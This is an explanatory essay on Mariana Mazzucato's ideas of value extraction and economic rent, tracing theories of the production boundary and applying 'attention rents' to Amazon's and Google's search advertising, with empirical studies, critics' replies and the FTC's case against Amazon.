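# Mariana Mazzucato on value extraction and rents in Big Tech and AI

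## What does Mazzucato mean by value extraction and rent?

Mariana Mazzucato is an economist who studies innovation and the role governments play in it. According to her CV (Mazzucato, 2025), she earned her doctorate at the New School for Social Research in New York and has been a professor at University College London since 2017. Her criticism of large technology companies, and lately of AI companies, is that some of their income is rent, meaning money they receive because of what they control, beyond anything they contributed. This criticism rests on an older, more general argument about how economists decide what counts as productive.

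In *The Value of Everything* (2018), Mazzucato asks when people have earned their high incomes and when they have merely taken them. Her first example is Lloyd Blankfein, who as chief executive of Goldman Sachs said in 2009 that his staff were among the most productive people in the world. A year earlier, the bank had helped to bring on a financial crisis. It earned $63 billion net between 2009 and 2016, so an economist who measures productivity by income has to agree with Blankfein, and Mazzucato wanted grounds for disputing his claim.

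### The production boundary

Her main tool is the production boundary, the line economists draw between activities that create value and activities that live off value created elsewhere. They have drawn it in very different places. In his *Tableau Économique* of 1758, François Quesnay held that all value came from the land. He placed farmers inside the boundary and left out landlords, as well as manufacturers, who only transformed what the land had yielded. Adam Smith, writing as Britain industrialised, moved manufacturing labour inside. He counted work as productive if it produced a lasting object, which excluded servants, lawyers, doctors, and the army and navy. Mazzucato points out that he did not apply this test consistently. He also reasoned that a worker who earns £1 for turning £1 of cotton into cloth that sells for £3 has added value, and by that test a cleaner or a mechanic can be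 productive too.

David Ricardo cared less about the kind of work than about what happened to the surplus, which is what an economy produces beyond what it needs to keep going. He thought industrialists would reinvest it and landlords would squander it. Karl Marx counted labour as productive only if it produced a surplus for a capitalist who makes goods or services. In his account, merchants and lenders take a share of that surplus for helping the capitalist sell and borrow, but they add nothing to it. Mazzucato's modern example of Marx's merchant is Amazon. This summary follows Mazzucato's reading of Marx. Tonak (2024), in *The Value of Marx in The Value of Everything*, disputes her understanding of his distinction and her terminology.

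All these schemes allowed for unearned income, but the marginalists, from the 1870s on, left no place for it. William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras tied value to marginal utility, the satisfaction a buyer gets from one more unit. Water is cheap, though nobody can live without it, because one more glass usually adds little, while diamonds are expensive because they are scarce. On this view, price measures value, and anything sold legally is productive. Little remained outside the production boundary except government and the people it supports.

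Mazzucato's explanation for the shift to marginalism is partly political. Socialists were using the labour theory of value to claim more of the product for workers, and capitalists needed a theory that showed them in a better light. Chivers (2018), in *Makers and takers*, says that nobody could find a general rule for turning the labour in a good into its price, which was probably the more important reason. Econlib's *Mazzucato missing on the margins* adds that marginal utility was a real scientific discovery, and that none of its three founders championed unfettered competition. Both points are fair as history, but they defend marginalism as a theory of prices. Mazzucato objects mostly to its later use as a theory of who deserves what. The American economist John Bates Clark openly used it that way when he wrote that a frictionless economy would give every agent of production the wealth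 which that agent creates.

Statisticians have continued to change which activities count as productive. Palladium's *Mariana Mazzucato Has Reinvigorated the Most Important Battle in Economics*, a 2019 review essay, recounts two cases from the book. In 1993, a revision of the international accounting rules began counting the margin between the interest banks charge and the interest they pay as a productive contribution by the banks. In 2013, the United States began to treat companies' research and development as final output instead of a cost, which added $400 billion, or 2.5% of GDP, to measured national income.

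### Creating value and extracting it

Mazzucato defines value creation as the process by which human, physical and intangible resources come together to produce new goods and services. Value extraction is "moving around existing resources and outputs" and gaining disproportionately from the trade. Moving existing goods counts as extraction only if the gain is out of proportion to the contribution. Wholesalers also move existing goods, and Mazzucato accepts that merchants and banks can be necessary to production.

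Her clearest case is BHS, a British retail chain that the entrepreneur Philip Green bought in 2004 for £200 million. While he controlled it, he and his family received roughly £580 million in dividends, rent and interest on loans to the chain. Green sold the business for £1 in 2015. It collapsed the following year, 11,000 people lost their jobs, and the pension fund, which had been in surplus when he bought the chain, had a £571 million deficit.

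Mazzucato's long list of extractive activities includes finance that mainly serves other finance, share buy-backs that raise executives' pay at the expense of investment, and patents that block rivals. But she does not permanently classify whole industries as productive or unproductive. She writes that finance that lent to risky long-term ventures would belong inside the production boundary, and that policy could put it there. She uses "unproductive" to describe how people run an activity and share its rewards, more than the activity itself. This is more sensible than Smith's rule about lasting objects, but much harder to apply. Aspromourgos (2018), in *Mazzucato on Value and Productive Activity*, reviewed the book particularly to clarify what "unproductive" means, since much of her criticism depends on it.

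### Three meanings of rent

Mazzucato sees rent as the main means of value extraction. The word "rent" has at least three meanings, and an income can be rent under one but not under another.

The classical meaning of rent starts from land. In Ricardo's account, all corn sells at the same price but costs less to grow on good land than on poor land. Tenant farmers compete for the good land by offering higher rents, until their extra profit has all gone to the landlord. Competition therefore transfers this profit rather than eliminating it, and the landlord receives it merely for owning something that nobody can make more of. Mazzucato extends the idea to other scarce assets, including patents, banking licences and the right to plead in court.

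Neoclassical economics, the mainstream school that grew out of marginalism, defines rent as what the owner of a resource receives above its opportunity cost, which is what the resource could earn in its best alternative use. Rent suggests that some barrier is limiting competition, and rivals should compete the rent away once that barrier is removed.

Mazzucato uses "rent" to mean income above what the recipient contributed to creating value. An invented example shows how far the three meanings of rent can differ. Suppose a firm makes medical scanners and takes in £100 million a year. Wages, materials and other running costs come to £65 million. The firm also pays a landlord £5 million for the bare land under its factory, for which the next-best tenant would pay £4 million. Investors have put in £100 million that could earn 10% elsewhere, so a normal return is £10 million. The remaining £20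 million is extra profit that the firm earns because of a patent on the scanner's detector.

| Part of the revenue | Classical rent | Neoclassical rent | Mazzucato's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for the land, £5m | £5m | £1m | £5m |
| Normal return, £10m | none | none | depends on what the investors contributed |
| Remaining surplus, £20m | £20m | £20m | depends on what the firm contributed |
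| Total | £25m | £21m | anywhere from £5m to £35m |

An accountant with some market quotations could fill in the first two columns. The third requires an estimate of how much of the surplus the firm created, which the accounts don't show. Suppose a public laboratory discovered the principle behind the detector and the firm did the engineering. If the engineering accounts for three-fifths of the £20 million surplus, the remaining £8 million is rent; if it accounts for all of it, there is no rent. The normal return of 10% a year is also open to question, because investors who arrived after the public had borne the worst of the risk may have contributed less than that return implies.

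Mazzucato later used a different test to sort rents. In *Mapping modern economic rents*, Mazzucato, Ryan-Collins and Gouzoulis (2023) separate good rents, which are key to innovation and growth, from bad rents, which contribute to stagnation and to inequality of wealth and income, with grey areas between them. They draw on the classical economists, the institutionalists of the early twentieth century, neoclassical theory and John Maynard Keynes's analysis of people who live off financial assets. They present their work as first steps towards a framework.

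A Schumpeterian rent, named after the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, is the temporary extra profit that an innovator makes until others catch up. It is the obvious candidate for a good rent. By the test of effects, it would seem good as long as the prospect of earning it encourages new products, and bad once its owner finds ways to stop others from catching up. The scanner patent might pass this test in its third year but fail it in its fifteenth, if by then the firm was using it mainly to keep better detectors off the market.

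The 2018 test was who had contributed what to creating a product, whereas the 2023 distinction between good and bad rents depends on their consequences. The two tests can give different results, since a lucky inventor might collect far more than the work was worth and still inspire many others to invent. Consequences are probably easier to study than contributions, but anyone who wants to call a particular rent bad still has to estimate how much innovation there would have been without it.

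### Can anyone measure contribution?

Małecka and Walsh (2020), in *Review of Mariana Mazzucato's 'The value of everything'*, sympathise with the project but make the most damaging objection to it. To say that an activity only appears to create value, one needs a view of what value is. They argue that Mazzucato does not supply one, beyond the presumption that growth and innovation are good and that societies have some identifiable common interests. Without a measure of contribution independent of price, calling an income a rent may mean little more than that its recipients have too much.

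A 2019 review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, addresses the same gap from the opposing side. The reviewer defends the view that individuals decide what is valuable to them and show it by paying, and objects that Mazzucato replaces this with society's collective choice. The reviewer also disputes two of her examples.

In 2014, the drug company Gilead priced Harvoni, a cure for hepatitis C, at $94,500 for a twelve-week course. Mazzucato wrote that drug prices were not falling. The Cato Institute's reviewer replies that by 2017 a comparable treatment had a list price of $26,400, or 72% less. The reviewer is right about this, which is awkward for a book that treats high drug prices as a settled feature of the industry. But such a large drop under competition also suggests that much of the original price had depended on weak competition. In the neoclassical sense,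 a large part of the $68,100 difference between the two prices looks like rent, which competition had removed by 2017, much as the theory predicts. The two sides disagree about whether Gilead had earned that money in the meantime as a reward for the risks of developing the drug, and the fall in price cannot settle the question.

The other example is venture capital. Mazzucato thinks the share that venture capitalists usually take when a young company goes public, about 20%, may be too high for the risk they run, given how often the state has paid for the earliest research. The reviewer answers that only one or two in ten of their investments succeed. That failure rate shows the business is risky, but whether the share is fair depends on how much the few winners bring in and who carried the losses before the venture capitalists arrived. Neither Mazzucato nor the reviewer gives those figures.

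The best reply in Mazzucato's own work is that the orthodox view has the same flaw. It holds that incomes are fair because they reward the production of something valuable, but it treats the income as proof of the value. She supports this with a dispute from the 1950s and 1960s. Joan Robinson and Piero Sraffa, at Cambridge in England, argued that nobody can add up a firm's different machines into one quantity of "capital" without first pricing them, and that those prices depend on the rate of profit, which the quantity of capital was supposed to explain. Paul Samuelson, their opponent at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, conceded the logic in 1966.

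This argument works against anyone who infers what a seller deserves from the price. It works less well against the weaker claim that buyers paid willingly, which doesn't depend on measuring contribution (though a man dying of thirst also pays willingly for water). It also doesn't settle the question of the scanner firm's £20 million, because showing that the other side has no measure of contribution doesn't provide one.

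Mazzucato more or less accepts this. She writes that the book does not try to argue for one correct theory of value, and that where to draw the boundary has always been as much a political matter as an economic one. She wants people to argue about it openly. Sayer (2020), in *Rentiership, 'improperty' and moral economy*, defends the line between earned and unearned income as a moral distinction from the outset, and calls the rentier economy unjust as well as dysfunctional. That position is coherent and perhaps more candid, but it means giving up the hope that economics alone could prove Blankfein wrong. It is also open to an objection from other critics of rent, reported by Birch and Ward (2023) in *Critical approaches to rentiership*, that talk of "makers" and "takers" implies a good, productive capitalism with a bad one attached to it.

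A middle course is to replace part of the judgement with something outsiders can check. *The Threat of Rent Extraction in a Resource-constrained Future* (Stratford, 2020) defines rent as a reward that lasts because its recipient controls assets others cannot quickly and widely replicate, and that exceeds proportionate compensation for the recipient's labour. Deciding what is "proportionate" still requires judgement, but whether competitors can copy an asset, and how quickly, are questions of fact.

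## How are dominant platforms said to extract rent?

Digital platforms make contributions even harder to measure, because many of the people who contribute to a platform don't work for it. A platform connects two groups, such as Google's searchers and advertisers or Uber's passengers and drivers, and earns money from at least one of them. Economists call this a two-sided market. Google doesn't charge searchers, because more searchers mean more clicks and more data about what people want, which make its advertising worth more. In her 2018 book, Mazzucato therefore treats searchers as suppliers who give Google their attention and personal data in return for search results.

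### Networks, data and public money

Many platforms have a network effect: the service becomes more useful to each user as more people or firms join. An early lead can last a long time because few people want to join a social network that none of their friends use. Data reinforces the lead, since a search engine with more users has more searches to learn from, and better results attract more users. When Mazzucato was writing, Google handled about 70% of online searches in the United States and 90% in Europe.

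Mazzucato accepts that these services are useful, sometimes very useful, but she objects to the terms a company can impose once people have no comparable alternative. Many publishers disliked Amazon's conditions but could not afford to leave. She also cites a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,500 American internet users, which suggested that people let companies track them out of resignation, not because they thought free services were worth the loss of privacy. If that is right, it weakens the Cato Institute reviewer's argument that people show what they value by paying for it.

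Mazzucato also puts most of what Google and Facebook earn outside the production boundary. National accounts measure these companies' output by the advertising they sell and leave out their free services. She thinks this is backwards, because search helps people, while advertising mostly helps companies take customers from one another. That is probably too harsh on advertising, which also tells people about things they didn't know they could buy. Tim O'Reilly, the founder of the technology publisher O'Reilly Media and later her co-author, has praised Google's practice of charging advertisers only when someone clicks, because it gives both Google and advertisers a reason to show ads that people want.

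She also argues that because taxpayers funded the internet and GPS, the public should share in the profits that companies make from them. This may be a good reason to tax those profits more heavily, but it doesn't explain why a few platforms earn so much, since the search engines that Google defeated had the same access to the internet.

### Digital feudalism

In a July 2019 essay on competition law, O'Reilly wrote that Amazon offered 120 million products in the United States, about a thousand times as many as a Walmart superstore. But shoppers choose among the few products on the screen, which Amazon selects. He compared Amazon's sellers to sharecroppers and its advertising business to a tax on them. He expected any abuse to harm sellers first, while customers still enjoyed low prices. Uber, one of Mazzucato's examples from 2018, fits that pattern. Between 2012 and 2016, the fare for Uber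 Black in San Francisco fell from $4.90 to $3.75 a mile, so passengers gained while drivers earned less.

Mazzucato took up the theme that October in a Project Syndicate essay on "digital feudalism". She compared platforms to seventeenth-century landowners and described personal data as central to their business. She borrowed the term "behavioural surplus" from Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School, who uses it for the data that a company collects about people's behaviour beyond what it needs to improve its service. The company uses this surplus to predict what people will do and sells the predictions to advertisers. Mazzucato wrote that platforms were "selling our future selves".

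Citing O'Reilly, Mazzucato also wrote in the essay that Amazon and Google controlled which products users saw, favoured their own brands and put companies that didn't advertise at a severe disadvantage. She didn't separate this complaint from the one about data, although a company could engage in either practice without the other.

### Network rents and algorithmic rents

*Public Value and Platform Governance* (Mazzucato, Entsminger and Kattel, 2020) describes two ways platforms collect rent. One is network monopoly rent, the income a platform gets from being the gatekeeper of a network that others cannot afford to leave. Suppose a bookshop makes £50,000 a year through an online marketplace and could make £20,000 by selling elsewhere. The marketplace could raise its fees by almost £30,000 a year without improving anything, and the shop would still stay. Some of that £30,000 may not be rent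 in Mazzucato's sense, because the marketplace helped bring the buyers together.

An algorithmic rent is income from controlling the ranking or matching system that determines who is seen. For example, a marketplace can move a bookshop's books down the page and then charge to move them back up, without having to threaten the shop with expulsion.

Mazzucato and colleagues argue that existing competition policy may not deal adequately with these practices. The best-known remedy is to break up the largest companies, but Mazzucato wrote in 2019 that there was no reason to assume many smaller Googles or Facebooks would behave differently. If a court divided Google into four search engines, each would still rank results and could still sell the top places. Dividing a social network might be worse, since it would separate friends, who might all drift back to whichever successor was largest.

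This underestimates the effect of competition. If one of the four search engines filled its first screen with poor advertisements, users who noticed the decline and could easily switch might try another. Breaking up companies would therefore probably work better for search than for social networks. It would work worst where people cannot tell that their results have deteriorated, which is the main subject of the next version of the theory.

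### How attention becomes money

O'Reilly, Mazzucato and the economist Ilan Strauss released the working paper *Algorithmic Attention Rents* in 2023, and the journal *Data & Policy* published it in 2024. According to the summary of the paper in Cambridge University Press' *Algorithmic rents*, platforms become better able to extract rents from users and suppliers as they grow, because their algorithms control attention.

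The theory starts from the political scientist Herbert Simon's 1971 remark that information consumes attention, so a wealth of information creates a shortage of attention. Search engines and online shops succeeded by easing this shortage. Google picked out the right page from billions, and Amazon did much the same for products. They did this so well that users learned to trust the top of the page and often didn't look much further.

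Growth in internet use then slowed. O'Reilly (2024), in *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents*, notes that the share of American adults using the internet rose from about 60% in 2000 to nearly 80% in 2011, but was stuck at 83% in 2013 and 2014. Investors still expected rapid growth, and executives held much of their pay in stock options, so the companies sought more revenue from existing users. They could get it by selling places above the organic results, which are those selected by the platform's own relevance ranking. O'Reilly calls the profits of the early, inventive period "rising tide rents" and those of the later period "robber baron rents".

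An attention rent is the user attention that a platform diverts from its best available results to more profitable ones. A pecuniary rent is the money it then collects from sellers or advertisers who need that attention. In a hypothetical example of how the first leads to the second, a thousand people search for a kettle, and each clicks on one of five kettles, which the platform's organic ranking orders from A to E. Because people trust the top position, it gets 40% of the clicks whichever kettle is there. The platform then starts to sell that position, and shows each kettle only once.

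| Position | Clicks | No advertising | E buys the top place | A buys it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | A | E (paid) | A (paid) |
| 2 | 250 | B | A | B |
| 3 | 150 | C | B | C |
| 4 | 120 | D | C | D |
| 5 | 80 | E | D | E |
| Clicks diverted to the advertisement | | 0 | 320 | 0 |
| Platform's advertising income | | £0 | £120 | £164 |

Kettle E is the worst of the five, and few people who click on it buy it, so its maker earns only 50p a click. At the bottom of the page, it gets 80 clicks and earns its maker £40. If the maker pays the platform 30p a click for the top position, it gets 400 clicks and the maker keeps £80. The other four kettles lose 320 clicks between them, which is the attention rent.

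A's maker earns £2 a click and has just lost 150 clicks, worth £300. E's maker won't pay more than 40p a click, because above that price it would do better at the bottom. A's maker therefore bids 41p and regains its 400 clicks for £164. It is £136 better off than in second place, but it is paying for a position it used to get for free. It may recover some of the cost by charging more for the kettle.

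In the last column, shoppers see the same page as they did before the platform sold advertising. No attention goes to a worse product, but the platform still collects £164 because A's maker pays to stop E's maker from taking the top position. An outsider who looked only for poor results at the top of the page would miss this payment. The example also depends on shoppers trusting the platform's ranking. If they ignored bad kettles wherever they appeared, E's maker would have no reason to buy the top position, and A's maker would have no reason to defend it.

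The organic ranking is the platform's own estimate of what users want, so a critic can ask how far the displayed page departs from it without first deciding what anyone deserves. The 2018 book had no similar comparison. Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato (2024), in *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents*, similarly define dominance as a platform's ability to disregard the full information in its ecosystem and still profit.

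The organic ranking can be wrong, though. A new kettle with no reviews might deserve a higher place, and advertising could be the only way for its maker to get it there. A platform could also adjust the organic ranking to favour profitable products, and comparing the page with that ranking would then understate how far the page departs from an unbiased one. We also cannot tell from the ranking how much of the £164 is a reasonable charge for running the shop, which the marketplace would have to fund in some other way if it took no commission.

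### From data to attention

Mazzucato changed her account of what platforms control in the 2023 paper with O'Reilly and Strauss. In 2019 she had put data at the centre and relied on Zuboff to explain why it mattered. The three now argued that the surveillance account was mistaken, and that data matters chiefly as a means of directing attention. O'Reilly was blunter in 2024, saying that the scarce resource large technology companies monopolise is "not our data" but our attention. He also defended their use of data, saying that they had succeeded by extracting useful signals from huge amounts of it and that critics now too often revile them for this.

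Zuboff's account and the attention-rent account can disagree about the same company. A search engine that collected no personal data but sold its top positions to inferior products would satisfy Zuboff and still collect attention rents. Zuboff would object to a search engine that recorded everything its users did, even if it used the records only to find them the best results and so collected no attention rents. Privacy law might restrain the second company but would do little to stop the first from collecting rents.

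Attention seems the better choice for identifying rent. A company may gather data without consent and still use it to provide something valuable, whereas placing a worse result above a better one takes something from both the user and the better seller. But focusing on attention leaves out some of what worried Mazzucato in 2019, such as companies' power to predict and influence what people do, which is objectionable even when nobody overpays. In a 2025 essay carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles, she still used the earlier vocabulary, describing the work on attention rents as another look at digital feudalism.

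### Innovation and ordinary capitalism

The objection that these companies make large profits because they keep inventing things doesn't account for their income from selling the top positions on an existing page. O'Reilly agrees that they kept innovating, and cites Amazon's cloud computing business, which opened an enormous new market. But that business's success doesn't explain why a kettle maker should have to pay for a position it had already earned.

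A defender of the platforms could reply that the prospect of advertising income persuaded investors to fund free search, and that advertising income now funds new inventions. Economists defend patents in much the same way. O'Reilly's best evidence against this is that Google published the design behind today's chatbots in 2017 but left start-ups to explore what it could do. He suspects that Google was protecting its search business, though he admits it may have lacked imagination. One case isn't enough to show how much innovation would continue if platforms earned less from advertising.

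Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, objects to the idea of digital feudalism. Mazzucato had quoted him approvingly several times in 2018, including his proposal that Amazon should pay the public for using its data. His 2022 *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* listed her among left-wing writers who had "flirted" with feudal concepts. He says that by "digital feudalism" she means the unearned income of technology platforms, and suggests such language may be a media-friendly way to recycle earlier arguments. He credits these writers with not claiming that capitalism is extinct.

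That is all he says about her by name, and it is a fair complaint about vocabulary. In the Marxist account that Morozov summarises, feudal lords used the threat of violence to take what peasants produced. Amazon's sellers can leave, though leaving may ruin them, and the theory of attention rents does not depend on a comparison with feudalism.

Morozov directs his detailed economic argument at Zuboff and two economists, Cédric Durand and Duncan Foley. Foley had compared the owners of intellectual property to someone who owns a waterfall and profits from it without working. Morozov answers that Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its spending on research and development from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent $42.7 billion in 2020 and employed more than a million people. He considers these companies capitalist producers and argues that calling them rentiers overlooks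 what they make. Durand called the critique salutary but defended his position in *Scouting Capital's Frontiers* (2022), and he responded to Morozov again in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* (2025).

These figures show that the companies are not idle landlords. They also count against Mazzucato's remark in 2019 that calling them "tech giants" wrongly implies that they invested in the technologies they profit from. But by her definition, a company can invest heavily and still receive more than it contributed. If the kettle marketplace spent its entire £164 on research, A's maker would still be paying for a position it used to have for free. Morozov concedes that Google's data holdings "merit a discussion of rent", and that digital giants lock in users and buy up challengers.

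Morozov argues more effectively against the view that data explains the profits. Spotify, the music-streaming service, also collects data about its users, but it spent $10 billion on music licences between 2006 and 2018 and lost $810 million in 2020. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned $41 billion that year. Morozov attributes much of Google's success to not paying publishers for the pages it indexes. If he is right, Zuboff and Mazzucato, in her 2019 work, focused on the wrong input. The attention theory fits this point better because it already treats websites as suppliers whose work makes the search results worth visiting.

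Morozov also argues that any well-funded company could build a rival index, and mentions the Japanese investor SoftBank, whose Vision Fund had $100 billion. Money could buy the computers and the engineers, but a new search engine would also have to learn from its users' clicks, so it would need millions of people to use it while its results were still worse than Google's.

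## Does the evidence from Amazon and Google show rent extraction?

Mazzucato and her co-authors tested the theory of attention rents on Amazon by comparing paid placement with the organic ranking. They infer that the platform is extracting rent where the two differ, without measuring anyone's contribution. They assume that the organic ranking is a fair estimate of what shoppers want, and that shoppers click on what is at the top even when something better is further down.

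### What shoppers click on

Rock, Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato (2023) tested the assumption about clicks in *Behind the Clicks*. They analysed the results of more than 2,000 product searches on Amazon, along with the three products that shoppers clicked most after each search. They compared these products by price, customer rating and relevance, which they measured by Amazon's organic ranking. They also estimated each product's "attention share", which adjusts its position on the page for how prominent it is on the screen. An econometric model then estimated how strongly each feature was associated with clicks, with the others held constant.

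Advertisements typically filled four of the top five places. The most-clicked advertised products cost 17% more on average than the most-clicked organic results and were a third less relevant. In the working paper, Rock and colleagues wrote that within the top five, neither lower relevance nor a higher price significantly changed what people clicked. They concluded that shoppers "satisfice", Herbert Simon's word for accepting something good enough instead of looking for the best. In the journal version, *Behind the clicks* (2024), they make the weaker claim that shoppers were less sensitive to relevance and price in the most prominent places, but that relevance still strongly predicted clicks overall. Amazon can therefore influence where shoppers' attention goes, but only within limits.

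O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato report further results from this work in *Algorithmic Attention Rents*. The first two rows of the page contained 78% of the most-clicked listings. In the best position, a product among the ten least relevant was as likely to be clicked as one of the five most relevant in an average position. They also write that advertisements duplicated 86% of organic listings.

The 86% figure presumably refers to the most-clicked organic listings, since it can hardly describe whole pages. Yu (2024), in *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising*, found that a page of Amazon results usually has 60 places, 12 of them advertisements, so the advertisements could duplicate at most a quarter of the 48 organic results. If that reading is right, many sellers whose products already ranked well were also paying for advertisements, like the maker of kettle A in the earlier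 example. Some may have been defending their position, while others may have wanted to appear twice.

The effect of a product's position on its sales is hard to separate from the effect of its popularity, because Amazon ranks products higher when it expects people to want them. To separate the two, Yu tracked daily changes in products' organic ranks, and found that position does affect sales. This supports the causal step that Rock and colleagues' argument needed.

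### Independent audits

Dash, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Sponsored is the New Organic*, applied the same measure to Amazon's American, Indian, German and French sites. They ran 4,800 searches and went through every page of results to see where the organic ranking placed the advertised products. In about 85% of searches, at least one advertisement came before the first organic result. For most searches, the average organic rank of these top advertisements was worse than 100th. When the researchers searched within one product category on the American site, 65% of the top advertisements were missing from the first three pages of organic results. When they searched all categories, as most shoppers do, 46% were missing.

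They also report that nearly 30% of the results were advertisements, but that figure is the number of advertisements divided by the number of organic results. By their counts, advertisements made up about 21% of all results, close to Yu's 12 in 60.

The studies mostly agree that advertised products cost more. Dash and colleagues found that the top advertised products cost more on average than the same number of top organic results in 71% of American cases and 81% of German ones. Yu, using data from 2022, found that the top advertised products cost 16% more than their organic counterparts, which is close to the difference Rock and colleagues found. The evidence that advertised products are worse is weaker. Their customer ratings were at least as good as those of the organic products in 56.5% of cases on the American site, but in only 40% in France. American shoppers who click on the first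 product they see therefore tend to pay more, but it isn't clear that they get a product other customers liked less.

### The case for advertising

According to Dash and colleagues, Amazon argues that sponsored results help new sellers who would struggle to earn a good organic rank. Amazon also labels the advertisements and accepts them only from sellers whose service it rates highly. Dash and colleagues reply that about half the top advertised products already had more than 1,000 customer ratings, while the median product in their American data had 57. They also cite a survey in which almost half the participants could not tell advertisements from organic results.

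Yu, however, found that advertising makes less established products more visible. The two findings are compatible because they involve different comparisons. A kettle with 2,000 ratings is well established compared with the median product, but it may be less established than the kettles at the top of the organic list, which is the comparison Yu made.

Search engines provide better evidence for the defence. Sahni (2020) compared two levels of advertising on a search engine and found that users, on average, preferred the higher one. The higher level also brought 10% more traffic to the newest tenth of websites, apparently because advertisements supplied information that the organic listings had missed. In a talk on the Amazon research, *Can advertising on Amazon create harms?* (2024), Strauss asked whether an advertisement adds any information if an algorithm has already ranked everything.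 Sometimes it does, particularly when the product or website is new.

Clicks are also an incomplete measure of welfare, since a shopper can click on a bad kettle and then buy a good one. Yu estimated a model of shoppers, sellers and Amazon from more than a million searches, then used it to simulate replacing every advertisement with an organic result. The effect depended on whether Amazon also changed its commission, the percentage it takes from each sale.

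| Effect of removing advertisements | Commission stays the same | Amazon resets its commission |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus (what shoppers gain beyond the price they pay) | +12.6% | −4.3% |
| Sellers' profits | +14.1% | −8.4% |

In the second case, Amazon raises its commission by 4.7 percentage points. Selling advertisements gives it less reason to do this, because a higher commission leaves sellers with less money to bid for them. Even with the higher commission, shoppers gain in nearly 40% of product markets. Yu found that advertising tended to be more useful in markets with fewer established products. Both shoppers and sellers would have preferred fewer advertisements than Amazon showed, so Yu considers a cap better than a ban.

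This is a strong argument against banning the advertisements, but it doesn't show that Amazon collects no rent. If Amazon could take much of the same money through commissions, its power probably comes from controlling a shop that sellers cannot afford to leave, and advertising is only one way of using that power. The estimates also assume that shoppers can judge products accurately, which Rock and colleagues dispute, although Yu got similar results after partly relaxing this assumption.

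### A yardstick that Amazon controls

Amazon's unpaid results are not neutral either. *How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its Brands in Search Results* (2021), by The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported that Amazon's own brands and exclusive products made up 5.8% of the sample but took the top place in search results 19.5% of the time. Amazon labelled most of these top results "featured from our brands" and called them sponsored in the page's code. They still appeared in a grid labelled as search results, so the line between paid and unpaid results was unclear.

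Chen and Tsai found a similar bias in the "Frequently Bought Together" recommendations. When Amazon ran out of a product and only other sellers had it, Amazon was 8 percentage points less likely to recommend it. Amazon can also change its ranking at any time. Waldfogel (2024) found that Amazon's ranking of its own brands changed in Europe, the United States and elsewhere, with no matching change for other common brands.

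Advertising can also affect the organic ranking, which depends partly on past clicks. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Amazon's internal experiments found that shoppers were 46 times more likely to click on a product when it was advertised. If a kettle's maker buys enough clicks through advertising, the kettle might eventually rank high in the organic results too, and a researcher who then compared the advertised and organic results would find nothing wrong.

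Cai, Gautier and Wolthoff (2026), in *Platform-Controlled Search and Distortions in Attention Allocation*, compare a platform with a hypothetical planner who cares only about welfare, rather than with the organic ranking. Their model has specialist products, which are excellent for the buyers who want them, and ordinary products, which suit everyone moderately well. Because the platform takes a share of sellers' profits, it shows specialist products only until the average buyer sees about one that they want. Showing more would mainly make the specialist sellers cut their prices. The platform gives most of the remaining space to ordinary products.

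Cai and colleagues use data on Amazon's product search and a public stand-in for Google's relevance data to estimate that buyers who cannot leave lose 63% of the planner's benchmark on Amazon and 44% on Google. These percentages are rough at best because the model has only two kinds of seller and one platform. The finding that the loss shrinks as buyers become more willing to leave is more useful.

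It is unclear how ready shoppers are to leave Amazon. Linden (2023), in *Tim O'Reilly on algorithmic tuning for exploitation*, suggests two possibilities. Each bad experience may make a shopper slightly less likely to return, in which case Amazon is already damaging its business, but too slowly for its executives to notice. Amazon would then have a reason to correct itself. Or shoppers may put up with deterioration until it passes some threshold, and Amazon may need pressure from regulators to change.

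### What the revenue shows

Strauss and colleagues report that Amazon's advertising business brought in $37.7 billion in 2022. In the third quarter of 2026, it brought in $19.64 billion, 11% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11% after Prime Day moves*, notes that this was $172 million less than in the second quarter. The two quarters together brought in about $39.5 billion, more than all of 2022.

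Sellers clearly find visibility on Amazon worth a lot of money. But some of the revenue Amazon earns from selling it pays for running the marketplace, and Amazon doesn't publish its advertising profit separately. Diverting a click to a worse product harms the shopper and the better product's seller, whether or not Amazon earns more than a normal return from it. So the Amazon studies give good evidence of attention rents, but much weaker evidence of the size of the pecuniary rents, the money Amazon collects by diverting attention.

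For Google, the authors have a theory and a history of its advertising but no comparable study of clicks, and they did not measure social media. Their measure would be harder to use on social media because people scrolling through a feed haven't searched for anything, and a ranking that a company designs to keep them scrolling may be a poor guide to what they want.

### The law and the two court cases

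Many competition lawyers doubt that a website can exploit its users for long, because competition is "just a click away". Strauss quotes the legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, who argued that monopoly isn't realistic if buyers can switch quickly and at no cost. In the legal article *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents*, Strauss and colleagues answer that this argument assumes well-informed shoppers who compare everything. They argue that shoppers who rely on the platform's ranking may keep clicking on worse products if the platform puts those first.

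Courts normally look for prices or profits above the competitive level. Strauss instead uses the organic ranking as his benchmark, and on this view a company has market power if it can profitably make its information worse. He doubts that more competition would cure many of the harms, and suggests that the FTC could use its authority over consumer protection and unfair methods of competition. He also admits it is unclear whether excessive advertising is always anti-competitive.

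The FTC and seventeen states sued Amazon for monopolisation in 2023. One of their allegations closely matches the theory of attention rents. They say Amazon replaced relevant organic results with advertisements and deliberately showed more "junk ads". According to the FTC, Amazon's internal studies showed that the extra advertising revenue outweighed the sales it lost through worse results. If the FTC can prove this, it will have better evidence than any outside researcher could collect.

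The FTC also alleges that Amazon penalises sellers who charge less elsewhere, for example by suppressing their products in search results. This fits network rent better, because it discourages sellers from using lower prices to draw shoppers to other websites. But Amazon would be using its control of the ranking to enforce the policy. Knox (2026) reports in *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing* that sellers think Amazon's fees and policies have become worse since the FTC sued.

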